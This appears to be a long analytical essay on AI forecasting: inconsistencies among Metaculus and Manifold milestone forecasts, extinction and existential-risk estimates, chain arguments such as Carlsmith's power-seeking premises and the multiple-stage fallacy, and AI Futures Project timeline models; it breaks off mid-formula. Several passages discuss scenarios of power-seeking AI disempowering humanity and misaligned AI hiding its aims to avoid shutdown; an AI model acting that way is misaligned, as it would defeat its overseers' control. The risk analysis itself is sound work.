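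Such a link seems likely, since faster research would bring the first milestone forward and shorten the wait for the next. But some of the conditions for weakly general AI have little to do with ability. For example, the system's training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams. A commenter on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* doubted that any developer would leave out SAT questions just to satisfy Metaculus. If a technicality like this delays weakly general AI while research continues, the first milestone will arrive late and the gap before the next will be short. So a forecaster could reasonably treat the arrival date and the gap as independent, though they would have to believe that technicalities matter about as much as the pace of research.

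### Older forecasts

The forum post *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* described this mismatch when the forecast dates were earlier. The mismatch remained in late October 2025, when the Metaculus question on the first milestone, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), had a median of October 2027.

| | Weakly general AI | Median gap | The two added | General AI | Superintelligence early by |
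|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | April 2026 | 25.8 months | June 2028 | January 2031 | 32 months |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 32.8 months | July 2030 | June 2033 | 35 months |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | 28.1 months | January 2030 | November 2030 | 10 months |

The forum post compared the gap forecast with the 57 months between the other two dates. But those 57 months are the wait for general AI, and the wait for superintelligence should be at least as long, so the mismatch was somewhat worse than the post's comparison suggests.

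The forecasts have become more consistent since October 2025 almost entirely because the median for general AI moved 31 months earlier. The median for weakly general AI moved six weeks earlier, and the separate forecast of the gap between the two shrank by less than five months. Much of the shift happened quickly, after spring 2026, when the Metaculus forecasts were still February 2033 for general AI and June 2028 for weakly general AI. There is no sign that forecasters were trying to make the three answers agree, so the mismatch could grow again if general AI starts to look harder to achieve.

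### Possible explanations

The gap question has far fewer forecasters than the other two, and people who choose to answer a question about superintelligence may expect faster progress than other forecasters. If the 357 people who answered it expected general AI by early 2029, for example, their answers could be consistent.

Another pair of Metaculus questions shows how different groups of forecasters can produce this kind of disorder. One is the question by casens about superintelligent AI, and the other is an older question about the gap between weakly general AI and the first "superintelligent oracle". Any superintelligent AI could presumably act as an oracle, so the oracle should come no later. In October 2025 the medians were in the right order, at 22.4 months for the oracle and 32.8 for superintelligent AI. But the upper quartiles were in the wrong order, at 159 months for the oracle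 and 135 for superintelligent AI. The oracle question had 240 forecasters and the other had 332.

Groups can give very different forecasts even when they define AGI the same way. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that definitions explain only some of the disagreement between forecasts. People with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

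Stale forecasts are another possible cause. A commenter on the forum post noted that it is hard to keep every forecast up to date. Forecasts of dates go stale even without news. In June 2025, Metaculus gave weakly general AI a 25% chance by 20 November 2025, with a median of February 2027 and an upper quartile of December 2029. Once that November had passed without the milestone, a forecaster with those numbers should have removed the 25% and scaled up the rest, which would move their median to the old 62.5% point, around spring 2028. A forecaster who never updated would still have a median of February 2027.

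This error makes superintelligence look too early. Time passing matters most for the nearest milestone, because more of its probability lies in the next year or two. Old forecasts therefore make the predicted date too early by more for weakly general AI than for general AI, while the gap forecast doesn't change just because time passes. Old forecasts are plausibly part of the explanation, but how much they explain depends on how many of them still affect the median.

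The definitions may matter more than either of these. The forum post's author couldn't tell which definition of weak AGI the gap question used. The question's title refers to "a (weak) AGI", and many readers may overlook the bracketed word and think of AGI. If they were estimating the gap from general AI, the mid-2026 medians would put superintelligence around March 2033, more than two years after general AI, and there would be no mismatch.

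People disagree about what these labels mean. In a January 2026 comment on the forum post *AI risk timelines*, fergusq argued that the conditions for weakly general AI are poor indicators of real AGI, and that meeting them wouldn't make a system dangerous. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the system that meets even the conditions for general AI won't deserve the name, although very few people had traded.

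Finally, Metaculus forecasters have little incentive to fix the mismatch. They earn points on each question separately, so someone who notices that the forecasts on two questions are inconsistent can improve their own answers but can't collect anything from the people who caused the inconsistency. Another commenter on the forum post suggested that the mismatch was an "unexploited arbitrage" opportunity, meaning a chance to make a sure profit from inconsistent prices, but Metaculus is not a market.

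The different groups answering each question and the unclear starting point probably matter most, because they would affect all three readings in the same way, and all three put superintelligence too early. Metaculus could test whether the different groups cause the mismatch by publishing the three medians for only the people who answered all three questions. If the mismatch remained, the most likely causes would be the definitions and stale answers.

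### Extinction and existential risk

Another pair of Metaculus forecasts seems much less consistent. will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024) had a forecast of 1.8% from 142 people in November 2025, and 1% from 168 people in mid-2026. But in October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022) put the risk at 40% if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2029, and at 29% if it arrives in the 2030s.

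The two questions are about different events. The second grew out of a discussion that elifland (2022) started in *Forecasting thread* by giving the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI for each period in which AGI might arrive. These forecasts had no five-year limit. An existential catastrophe also includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Extinction by AI within five years is one kind of existential catastrophe, so it should have the lower probability, and it does.

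The figures are therefore coherent if forecasters expect nearly all existential catastrophes to come more than five years after AGI, or to leave survivors. Other Metaculus forecasts make the first possibility less plausible. In November 2025, 74 forecasters on one question gave only a 1% chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. On another question, 71 forecasters estimated when the last human would die if an AI catastrophe caused extinction before 2300. Their median was July 2046, so they apparently don't expect most of the extinction risk to come after 2100.

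An earlier set of forecasts for the existential risk question covered every AGI arrival period up to 2099. The risk ranged from 50% for the earliest periods to 15% for the last. The overall risk if AGI arrives by 2099 is an average of these figures, weighted by the chance of each period, so it must be at least 15% regardless of when AGI arrives. If AI has only a 1% chance of nearly wiping out humanity before 2100, almost all of the 15% has to come from catastrophes that leave many people alive. These would have to be about 14 times as likely as near-extinction, though some people expect an outcome of this kind, in which AI takes control without killing everyone.

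Two more questions suggest that the 1% may be too low. In spring 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurs, would be due to AI, and a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, would reduce the population by 95% or more. Treated as one person's beliefs, these multiply to a 7.5% chance of AI killing at least 95% of people if a global catastrophe were certain. For that chance to be 1%, the chance of a global catastrophe would have to be about 13%. The 7.5% ceiling is also only half the lowest figure for existential risk, so survivable catastrophes would again have to account for the rest.

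Scoring may explain much of the contrast. Someone who gives extinction a 30% chance will lose points if humanity survives and can't gain any if it doesn't, so a forecast near zero scores best whatever the forecaster believes. The existential risk question is scheduled to resolve in January 2125, when almost none of today's forecasters will be alive, so the score hardly matters and people may be more willing to give their real opinion. Neither question measures belief well, but the extinction forecasts are probably biased downward.

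In the original discussion, elifland showed how one person can avoid these problems. The forecast gave a probability for each arrival period as well as the risk if AGI arrived then:

| AGI arrives | Chance | Existential risk if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% |

Multiplying each pair and adding the results gives 50.45%, which matches elifland's separate estimate of about 50%. This check was possible because one person had written down every number. A commenter still had to ask which definition of AGI elifland was using.

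### Prices that people can trade on

People in a prediction market trade tickets like those in the Dutch book example, so inconsistency does create a sure profit there. Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released* includes two linked events on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Traders gave a 64% chance that a public model would score over 45% and a 50% chance that one would score over 65%. These probabilities are in the right order, since any model that scores over 65% also scores over 45%.

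Suppose the price for the higher score rose to 70 cents, above the price for the lower score. A trader could buy a $1 ticket on the lower score for 64 cents and a $1 ticket against the higher score for 30 cents. At least one ticket must pay, so the trader would spend 94 cents and get back at least a dollar. This is a Dutch book against the market rather than a single forecaster. Such trades push the prices back into order.

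Correcting inconsistent forecasts about events years away may earn traders too little to be worthwhile. If a platform pays no interest on the money spent and a bank pays 4% a year, a dollar due in ten years is worth only 68 cents now. Two ten-year forecasts could therefore be up to 32 points out of order before correcting them earned more than a savings account. Play money can't earn bank interest, but traders can still use their limited funds on questions that resolve sooner.

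The same calculation applies to the Metaculus forecasts if early arrival means a short gap and every probability is treated as a market price. For March 2028, a trader could bet on general AI at 25 cents and against superintelligence at 65 cents. The 90 cents would return at least a dollar within about 21 months, or about 6% a year. For November 2030, the two bets would cost 96 cents and return less than 1% a year. Traders would probably correct only the March 2028 error.

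Even the first trade needs a market on the date of superintelligence, which the gap question doesn't provide. A trader who could bet only on the two dates and the gap would have no sure profit, because the mismatch disappears if the gap is independent of the arrival date. Platforms would have to let people bet on combinations of events, as combinatorial markets do.

Real-money prediction markets have so far had little trading on advanced AI milestones. The magazine Asterisk (2026) published an analysis of Kalshi and Polymarket, the two large real-money platforms, by a former chief technology officer of Metaculus who now runs an AI forecasting company. About 90% of Kalshi's trading is on sports. The few dozen AI markets judged potentially useful in the analysis had about $25 million in total trading, compared with $3.8 billion for markets on risks such as wars. Most of the AI markets were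 about which company would have the best model on a certain date, sometimes within a week, so they can't show whether traders' views on general AI and superintelligence are consistent.

More trading was associated with greater accuracy in markets that lasted at least 90 days, which made up about a quarter of the sample. Shorter markets showed no significant relationship. This is mildly encouraging for forecasts of AI milestones, which are long-term, but the markets in the sample ended within about two years. Too few questions overlapped to compare real-money platforms with Manifold or Metaculus, so there is no direct evidence that real money makes long-range AI forecasts more accurate or more consistent.

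Differing definitions also make it risky to bet on one platform against another. The Manifold market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 started from the Metaculus question, but its author decided to rely on expert consensus instead of that question's strict criteria. Someone who bought on one platform and sold on the other could have lost both bets.

Another Manifold market lets traders bet directly on whether AGI and superintelligence will come within six months of each other. The site's users decide both dates by majority vote in monthly polls that don't define either term. When the market opened, a third of respondents already believed that weak AGI existed. The polls could in principle date superintelligence before AGI, and the market has a rule for that case. Traders have to forecast how people will use the words, so a coherent set of prices might give little information about the technology.

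Metaculus has also tried conditional questions, in which forecasters estimate how likely one event is if another happens. According to Asterisk, these pose serious technical barriers for forecasters, and the people who might use the answers haven't taken them up. A conditional question on superintelligence given general AI would test the second link of the chain directly, without starting from the weakly general system.

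## Arguments that multiply the probabilities of successive stages

In a published chain argument, the same author or authors estimate the probability of every step, explain each estimate and multiply them, so readers can check the whole calculation. On a forecasting platform, different people answer each question in the chain. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used a chain argument to estimate the chance that AI systems permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used one to estimate the chance that AI can do nearly all human work by 2043. Both estimates were low, and critics reply that multiplying the probabilities of many steps gives a low number for almost anything.

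### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers what it calls APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would achieve. Each probability below is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

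| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive systems that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
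| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the product of his probabilities to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit every premise. The product ranged from about 1% to about 40% across low-end and high-end versions of the estimate.

In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% without giving new numbers for the premises. Even if the first two premises were certain, the original probabilities of the other four would multiply to only 9.9%, so Carlsmith must have become more worried about a later premise or about catastrophes outside the chain.

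Carlsmith also gives a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. It drops the premise about incentives and merges the last three. Any future that satisfies all six premises also satisfies these three, so the short version should be at least as probable, but it comes out half a percentage point lower, a difference too small to matter for such rough numbers. The similar results suggest that the number of steps isn't what makes the estimate low, although Carlsmith already had the six-premise answer in mind when writing the shorter version.

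### Ten steps to transformative AGI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) was an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to include physical work and wide deployment, and called it "transformative AGI".

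| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| Someone finds a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs under $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human | 16% |
| Companies develop cheap, capable robots and build them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
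| Warnings from AI itself don't delay progress | 90% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.40%, as they report.

The cost step reduces the result most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that computer hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the human brain, and they expect it to improve by at most a factor of about 100. AGI would therefore be affordable only if it needed about 1,000 times less computation than a brain. They are 80% confident that it will need between 10,000 times less and 10,000 times more. A bell curve on a logarithmic scale with that spread, centered on the brain's computation, gives about a 17% chance that AGI would need little enough, close to their 16%. Centering the curve on a tenth of the brain's computation raises the chance to 26%.

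The cost and chip steps both depend on how much computation an AGI needs. If an AGI is cheap to run, the most likely reason is that it needs little computation, and then the world also needs fewer chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they raised the chip estimate for this kind of reason, so the disagreement is about whether 46% is high enough.

The five steps about derailment may also count some risks twice. Their probabilities multiply to 38%, implying a 62% chance that something derails progress even though all the technical steps succeed. But if companies have already built cheap AGI, robots and enough chips by 2043, no war or depression has stopped them. The calculation is correct only if each technical probability is estimated on the assumption that nothing derails progress. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that some steps might make more sense in a different order, and say that they kept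 the positive and negative factors grouped. If the technical probabilities already allow for wars and regulation, the overall probability is the product of the first five steps, 1.1%.

Changing every step by the same amount, with an upper limit of 99%, has these effects:

| Change to every step | Carlsmith | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points lower | 1.6% | 0.03% |
| As published | 5.1% | 0.40% |
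| 5 points higher | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| 10 points higher | 12.5% | 2.2% |
| 20 points higher | 25% | 7.2% |

Raising every stage's probability by ten percentage points multiplies Carlsmith's result by 2.4 and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's by 5.5. The table supports Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's claim that readers who substitute their own numbers will find it hard to get above 10%. They concede that this difficulty is "by construction", because multiplying ten probabilities nearly always gives a low result.

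### Six stages of doom

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for US president. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and multiplied these to get a forecast of about 2% (0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%). Trump won the nomination. In March 2016, when Trump had passed four of the stages, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used the forecast as an example of what he called the multiple-stage fallacy.

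The first is failing to update on the earlier stages. Silver's numbers implied that a candidate who had passed four stages would have a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump about 75%. In a world where Trump gets that far, Silver was wrong about his appeal and the rules help the front-runner. Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* notes that by January 2016 Trump had lasted long enough for the nomination rules to favor him. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know they should assume the earlier stages were passed rarely update as much when they imagine those events as they would if they saw them happen.

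The second part is ignoring other routes to the outcome and so including stages it doesn't need. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the sixth, a fight at the party convention, never took place.

The third part is a reluctance to give high probabilities. The market's 75% for the last two stages corresponds to about 90% for one and 80% for the other, which would have sounded overconfident without a market to justify them. A ten-step chain reaches 50% only if its steps average about 93%. Someone who never goes above 80% will give any ten-step chain at most 11%, whatever its subject. A skeptic who wants a low answer can therefore get one by listing more stages.

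The Trump case is weaker evidence against the method than it looks. Raising the chance of passing both of the last two stages from 25% to 75% increases Silver's forecast only from 1.6% to 4.7%, so most of the surprise came from the first four. Market prices also reflected months of polls and rivals dropping out, which is more information than the fact that Trump had passed four stages. And one event can't show that a 2% forecast was wrong, although Silver later conceded that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*.

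### Whether it is a fallacy

The product rule is a theorem, so multiplying correct conditional probabilities always gives the correct probability that every stage happens. If the resulting forecast is wrong, either an input is wrong or the outcome can happen without all the stages. A critic should therefore be able to name the stage whose probability is too low or describe the missing route. Several commenters on Yudkowsky's post complained that the word "fallacy" lets critics avoid doing either.

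Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that someone frozen after death is later revived. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had estimated each probability on the assumption that nothing earlier had gone wrong. For example, his chance that the cryonics organization fails assumed that society hadn't collapsed. The estimate also assumed revival by scanning the brain and simulating it, but Kaufman put the chance of the main alternative, physically reviving the body, at under 0.1%.

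Kaufman accepted two of the criticisms in part. Kaufman agreed that it is really hard to fully imagine a world that has passed several surprising stages, and that this is a reason to take such estimates less seriously. Kaufman also agreed that the first version of the estimate had too many "something else goes wrong" categories, which together gave a 75% chance of failure, and later cut them back. But Kaufman denied being a motivated skeptic, and reported having hoped that cryonics would work and having decided in advance what probability would be enough to sign up.

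A commenter on Yudkowsky's post explained why the updating is hard. Kaufman estimated only about a 3% chance that everything would go well up to revival. If it did, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics becoming popular and well funded, that would also improve the odds of nearly every later step. With about 30 steps, nobody can search for all such reasons.

Kaufman defended the method by pointing out that businesses routinely use it to predict what share of visitors will become customers, and that it works much better there than guessing the overall share directly. Another commenter recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used it all the time. These examples show that the method can work, but businesses can measure how many visitors pass each step, and nobody has such data for the steps to superintelligence.

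A more recent exchange shows that supposing the earlier stages doesn't end the argument. A philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%:

- 90% that someone builds superintelligent agents
- 30% that ordinary training doesn't align them
- 30% that better methods don't either
- 40% that no near miss leads people to shut them down
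- 80% that the AI is then able to win

The blogger knew about the fallacy and replied that each number already assumed the earlier failures. The blogger had defended the middling numbers partly by taking an "outside view" of each step, meaning a general expectation about claims of that kind. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that an outside view makes little sense deep inside a chain, where the forecaster should be imagining one specific world. Harms also listed routes that the chain leaves out, including people deliberately misusing AI. The blogger had put misuse at 8%, three times the product of the chain's probabilities.

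Argument matters most at the conditional steps. If ordinary training and better methods have both failed, alignment is probably hard, and the AI may also be good at hiding its aims, which would make near misses rarer. But visible failures at the earlier stages might make governments more willing to act. The 40% estimate could therefore be too low or too high, and settling it requires arguing about what such a world would be like.

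### The two chains at the end of 2026

Some early steps in both chains now look much more likely than their authors thought. AI agents finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and do a growing share of the leading laboratories' research. Companies compete to sell these agents. Carlsmith's first two premises are therefore close to settled, although people can still dispute whether today's systems have all three APS properties. AI's growing abilities don't settle the remaining premises, which are about alignment, deployment and human responses.

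For Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, progress bears most directly on the algorithms and the speed of learning. Their result changes as follows if the early steps become certain and the others keep their published values:

| Steps treated as certain | Product |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Algorithms and fast learning | 1.7% |
| Algorithms, fast learning and running costs | 10.4% |

These figures are probably too low, because of the first part of Yudkowsky's fallacy. The algorithms have advanced faster than a 60% chance by 2043 would suggest, which is evidence that the later steps are also easier. AI that does research can help design chips and robots. Fast progress could also make some steps harder, since Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect regulation and war to become more likely as AGI approaches. But keeping the total below 1% now requires being very pessimistic about robots, chips, running costs or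 derailment, because the difficulty of the software can no longer justify such a low figure.

### What Carlsmith's reviewers answered

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities for the premises. Its instructions, Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, say that the claims are imprecise and ask only for rough numbers. The 12 reviewers' estimates of catastrophe by 2070 ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Five of them show the pattern:

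| Reviewer | Alignment is much harder | Humanity loses power | Catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 75% | 95% | 65% |
| Lifland | 75% | 80% | 30% |
| Tarsney | 50% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Garfinkel | 15% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

Reviewers who gave a high probability that alignment is hard also tended to give a high probability of loss of power, even though they were told to assume that alignment is hard when answering the question about loss of power. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) converted the answers to log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, which spreads out probabilities near 0% and 100%, and found that most of the correlations between them were positive. However, the essay warned readers to put almost no trust in statistics from so few people.

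Ten reviewers answered the first five premises separately. The correlation between their answers on alignment and loss of power is 0.91, or 0.68 without Thorstad, whose answers are extreme. The correlation between their answers on incentives and high-impact damage is 0.64. Eight of the ten pairs of premises have a positive correlation. Both exceptions involve the first premise, on whether APS systems will be feasible by 2070, so expecting AI soon is evidently separate from expecting it to go badly.

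Correlation between people's answers is different from dependence between events. If Ann gives each of two steps a 90% chance, Bob gives each 10%, and both consider the steps independent, their answers still correlate perfectly. If everyone instead agrees that the first step has a 50% chance and that the second is certain to follow it, the answers don't vary, so there is no correlation to measure, even though the second step depends entirely on the first. The reviewers' correlations therefore don't show that any reviewer multiplied badly, and may only show that some people are more worried about AI than others.

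For a reader who doesn't know which reviewer to believe, the disagreement between Ann and Bob works like a shared cause. A reader who thinks the two equally likely to be right should give the first step 50%. If that step happens, Ann is then nine times as likely as Bob to be right, and the probability of the second step rises to 82%. The chance of both steps is therefore 41%, not the 25% from multiplying 50% by 50%.

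The same effect appears in the reviewers' actual estimates. Averaging the ten reviewers' answers to each premise and multiplying the averages gives 5.5%, while multiplying each reviewer's answers and averaging the products gives about 10%. The first method combines one person's optimism about alignment with another's pessimism about loss of power, although hardly anyone holds both views.

Multiplying medians is also misleading. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which rebuilt Carlsmith's chain as interactive software, reports a median of 9.15% among the reviewers, but the median of their own overall estimates is just under 3%. The higher figure is probably a product of median answers, since multiplying the ten reviewers' median answer to each premise gives about 10%. The paper also fits a curve to the spread of answers on each question. The resulting distribution puts only about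 5% of experts above 27%, but three of the 12 reviewers gave 30% or more. Fitting each question separately probably explains part of the difference, because it ignores the tendency of some people to give high answers throughout.

Some reviewers shared Yudkowsky's concern. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but he gave an overall estimate of 65% and mentioned the multiple-stage fallacy in his review. Another reviewer, Nate Soares, left out the premise about incentives and merged the last three premises into one, to which he assigned 95%. Multiplying this by his 85% for feasibility and 95% for alignment being hard gives 77%.

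### Distributions in place of single numbers

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* replaces each factor in a product with a range of values, and Bates applied this method to AI risk in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. Bates asked 42 people interested in the subject to estimate the probability of each step in a version of Carlsmith's chain that assumes AGI exists. Bates then built 5,000 artificial forecasts, drawing one respondent's answer at random for each step. The main result was a 1.6% risk of catastrophe, far below what the respondents had estimated when asked directly.

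Replies to the forum version of the essay, *Dissolving AI Risk*, showed how much the result depends on how one summarizes the same answers. As the typical answer, Bates used the geometric mean of the odds, which is calculated by multiplying everyone's odds together and taking the nth root, where n is the number of people.

| Method | Risk |
|---|---|
| Direct question, typical answer | 23.2% |
| Typical answer to each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
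| Average answer to each step, then multiply | 9.7% |
| 5,000 random forecasts, average | 9.7% |
| Each person's own product, typical result | 2.3% |
| 5,000 random forecasts, typical result | 1.6% |

The chain runs only once, so a reader who thinks the random forecasts are equally likely to be right should use the average of their products, 9.7%, rather than the geometric mean, 1.6%. A few very low answers can greatly reduce the geometric mean but can reduce the average only slightly. When Bates removed the lowest 10% of answers, the geometric mean rose to about 7%. In an earlier survey of researchers working on long-term AI risk, all 44 people gave a figure above 1.6%.

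Drawing each answer from a different person adds a second problem, and Bates acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated. Ten of the 42 respondents (24%) gave all 19 of the answers below 10%. If those answers are scattered at random, about 38% of the artificial forecasts contain at least one, a larger share than in the survey.

Bates also concluded that humanity more likely than not lives in a world where the risk is below 3%. This conclusion treats each forecast as a possible world, but disagreement between people isn't the same as uncertainty about the world. A commenter imagined one respondent who thinks survival depends on a coin flip and another who thinks alignment is equally likely to be very easy or very hard. Both would answer 50%, so the simulation would treat them identically. If everyone were like the first respondent, there would be no low-risk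 worlds. To get a distribution over worlds, a survey would have to ask each respondent for their own distribution.

Distributions are still useful for representing one forecaster's uncertainty about a quantity that affects several steps, such as the amount of computation an AGI needs. Drawing one value for that amount and using it in both the cost step and the chip step would keep the two steps consistent, which a single number for each step can't do.

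### Arguments from many routes

Listing many ways for something to happen can make it look too likely, just as listing many requirements can make it look too unlikely. In Harms's example, humanity can survive superintelligence for the next hundred years only by surviving it in 2026, then in 2027 and so on. Someone who knows little about 2093 may consider 99% a cautious estimate of the chance of surviving that year. A 99% chance for every year implies a 63% chance of disaster within the century. Keeping the chance of disaster at 5% requires 99.95% for each year, which sounds overconfident. People who avoid extreme probabilities will therefore overestimate the combined risk when there are many small risks.

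Ignoring shared causes also inflates the total. Suppose a forecaster lists ten routes to an AI takeover and gives each a 10% chance. Adding them gives 100%, and treating them as independent gives 65%. But suppose every route requires the AI to be both misaligned and far more capable than people, which has a 20% chance, and each then has an independent 50% chance of working. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is just under 20%, and adding ten more such routes can't raise it above 20%.

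Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed about how to frame the problem. Soares argued that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right, so a list of requirements for catastrophe makes the risk look too small. Lifland had a similar complaint. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* said that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster happens by 2070, which sounded high. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* reports that people who discussed the software model agreed that Carlsmith's chain leans towards optimism, but thought that switching to a model with the opposite bias would be no better.

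Framing the argument in terms of catastrophe or survival makes no difference to a coherent forecaster, whose probabilities for the two add up to 100%. Carlsmith restated the argument in positive terms by subtracting each of the same six numbers from 100%. This could not reveal a conflict, because both versions contain the same judgments. Testing for one would require a separate chain of steps leading to survival, such as solving alignment, every major developer using the solution, and nobody removing it later.

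### A test for any chain

A reader can check a chain of this kind without being an expert on any of its steps:

1. Estimate the final event directly before looking at the steps. Then work out the average probability that each step would need to match the estimate. For a 30% estimate and six steps, it is 82%. If 82% seems too confident for any step whatever it is about, the number of steps is deciding the answer.
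2. At each step, describe how the world got past the earlier ones, and only then choose a number. If the number is the same as it would have been without them, look for a reason why they make no difference.
3. Ask whether the final event could happen if this step failed. If so, estimate the probability of that route and add it to the product.
4. Merge neighboring steps and judge them as one question. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's last five steps become a single claim that, even with the technology ready, there is a 62% chance that something derails AGI. Anyone who finds that too high should raise some of the five numbers.
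5. Write a separate chain for the opposite outcome, including every route to it. If the chain for catastrophe gives 5% and the one for survival gives 35%, the missing 60% has to go somewhere, and the likeliest places are the steps with middling answers and little argument behind them.

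## Timeline models that simulate one milestone after another

A chain argument gives one probability for its last step, while a simulation model generates thousands of possible futures, each with its own date for every milestone. Forecasters then estimate the probability of an outcome by counting the futures in which it occurs. The best-known models of this kind come from the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. He and a colleague, Eli Lifland, were among Carlsmith's reviewers.

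*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. It came with two models, one for the date of the first milestone and one for what happens afterwards. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both with a single model, the *AI Futures Model*, and it has updated its forecasts three times since.

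### The milestones

The current model tracks five milestones. "Research taste" means skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | Replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Do the same, and match the company's top researcher in research taste, so that human researchers become obsolete |
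| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Exceed the top researcher by twice the gap between the top and the median researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Exceed the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

A SAR must also qualify as an AC, so the first link is an entailment. SIAR and TED-AI don't entail each other, because SIAR concerns only AI research, while TED-AI covers nearly all cognitive work. The 2025 models started from a more demanding milestone than AC, the "superhuman coder". With 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 superhuman coders for every engineer it has, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer.

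### One simulated run

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, used two methods to date the superhuman coder. The simpler one extends METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, known as the time horizon. A run with Lifland's median inputs goes like this:

1. Take the current time horizon, 15 minutes, and draw the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. The median is 10 working years, or 20,000 hours, which is about 16 doublings away.
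2. Draw the time that one doubling takes. The median is 4.5 months.
3. Draw the shape of the trend. There is a 45% chance that the doubling time stays constant, a 45% chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and a 10% chance that each takes 10% more. The 16 doublings take about 73 months if the doubling time is constant and 37 if it shrinks.
4. Add about 4 months to make the system fast and cheap enough, and subtract about one month because companies have better models than they release.
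5. Speed everything up to allow for AI's growing help with the research.

The last step moves the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder from mid-2031 to September 2028 if the doubling time is constant, and from mid-2028 to January 2027 if it shrinks.

The second method starts from the date when AI masters a set of AI research tasks, then adds the time needed to cross further gaps, such as handling larger codebases and working without feedback. Lifland's median estimates for the gaps add up to about 42 months at the 2024 pace of progress, but the median total is longer because the estimates are skewed toward longer times.

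For each later milestone, the companion model drew the time that human researchers would need without AI and divided it by the speed-up from AI. A commenter on the newsletter Interconnects summarized the step from superhuman coder to SAR as perhaps five years of unassisted human work. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would make the work go 8.5 times faster, which would shorten five years to about seven months, or less if the speed-up kept growing. The model added the result to the coder's date to get the SAR's date, then repeated the process up to ASI.

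The current model doesn't draw separate gaps. Each run draws one set of inputs, calculates how coding ability and research taste grow over time, and records when they pass each threshold. The pace after SAR depends mainly on a ratio, b, which is the time that each doubling of AI's research speed-up takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. If the first doubling takes a time T, ten doublings take

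T × (1 − b¹⁰) / (1 − b).

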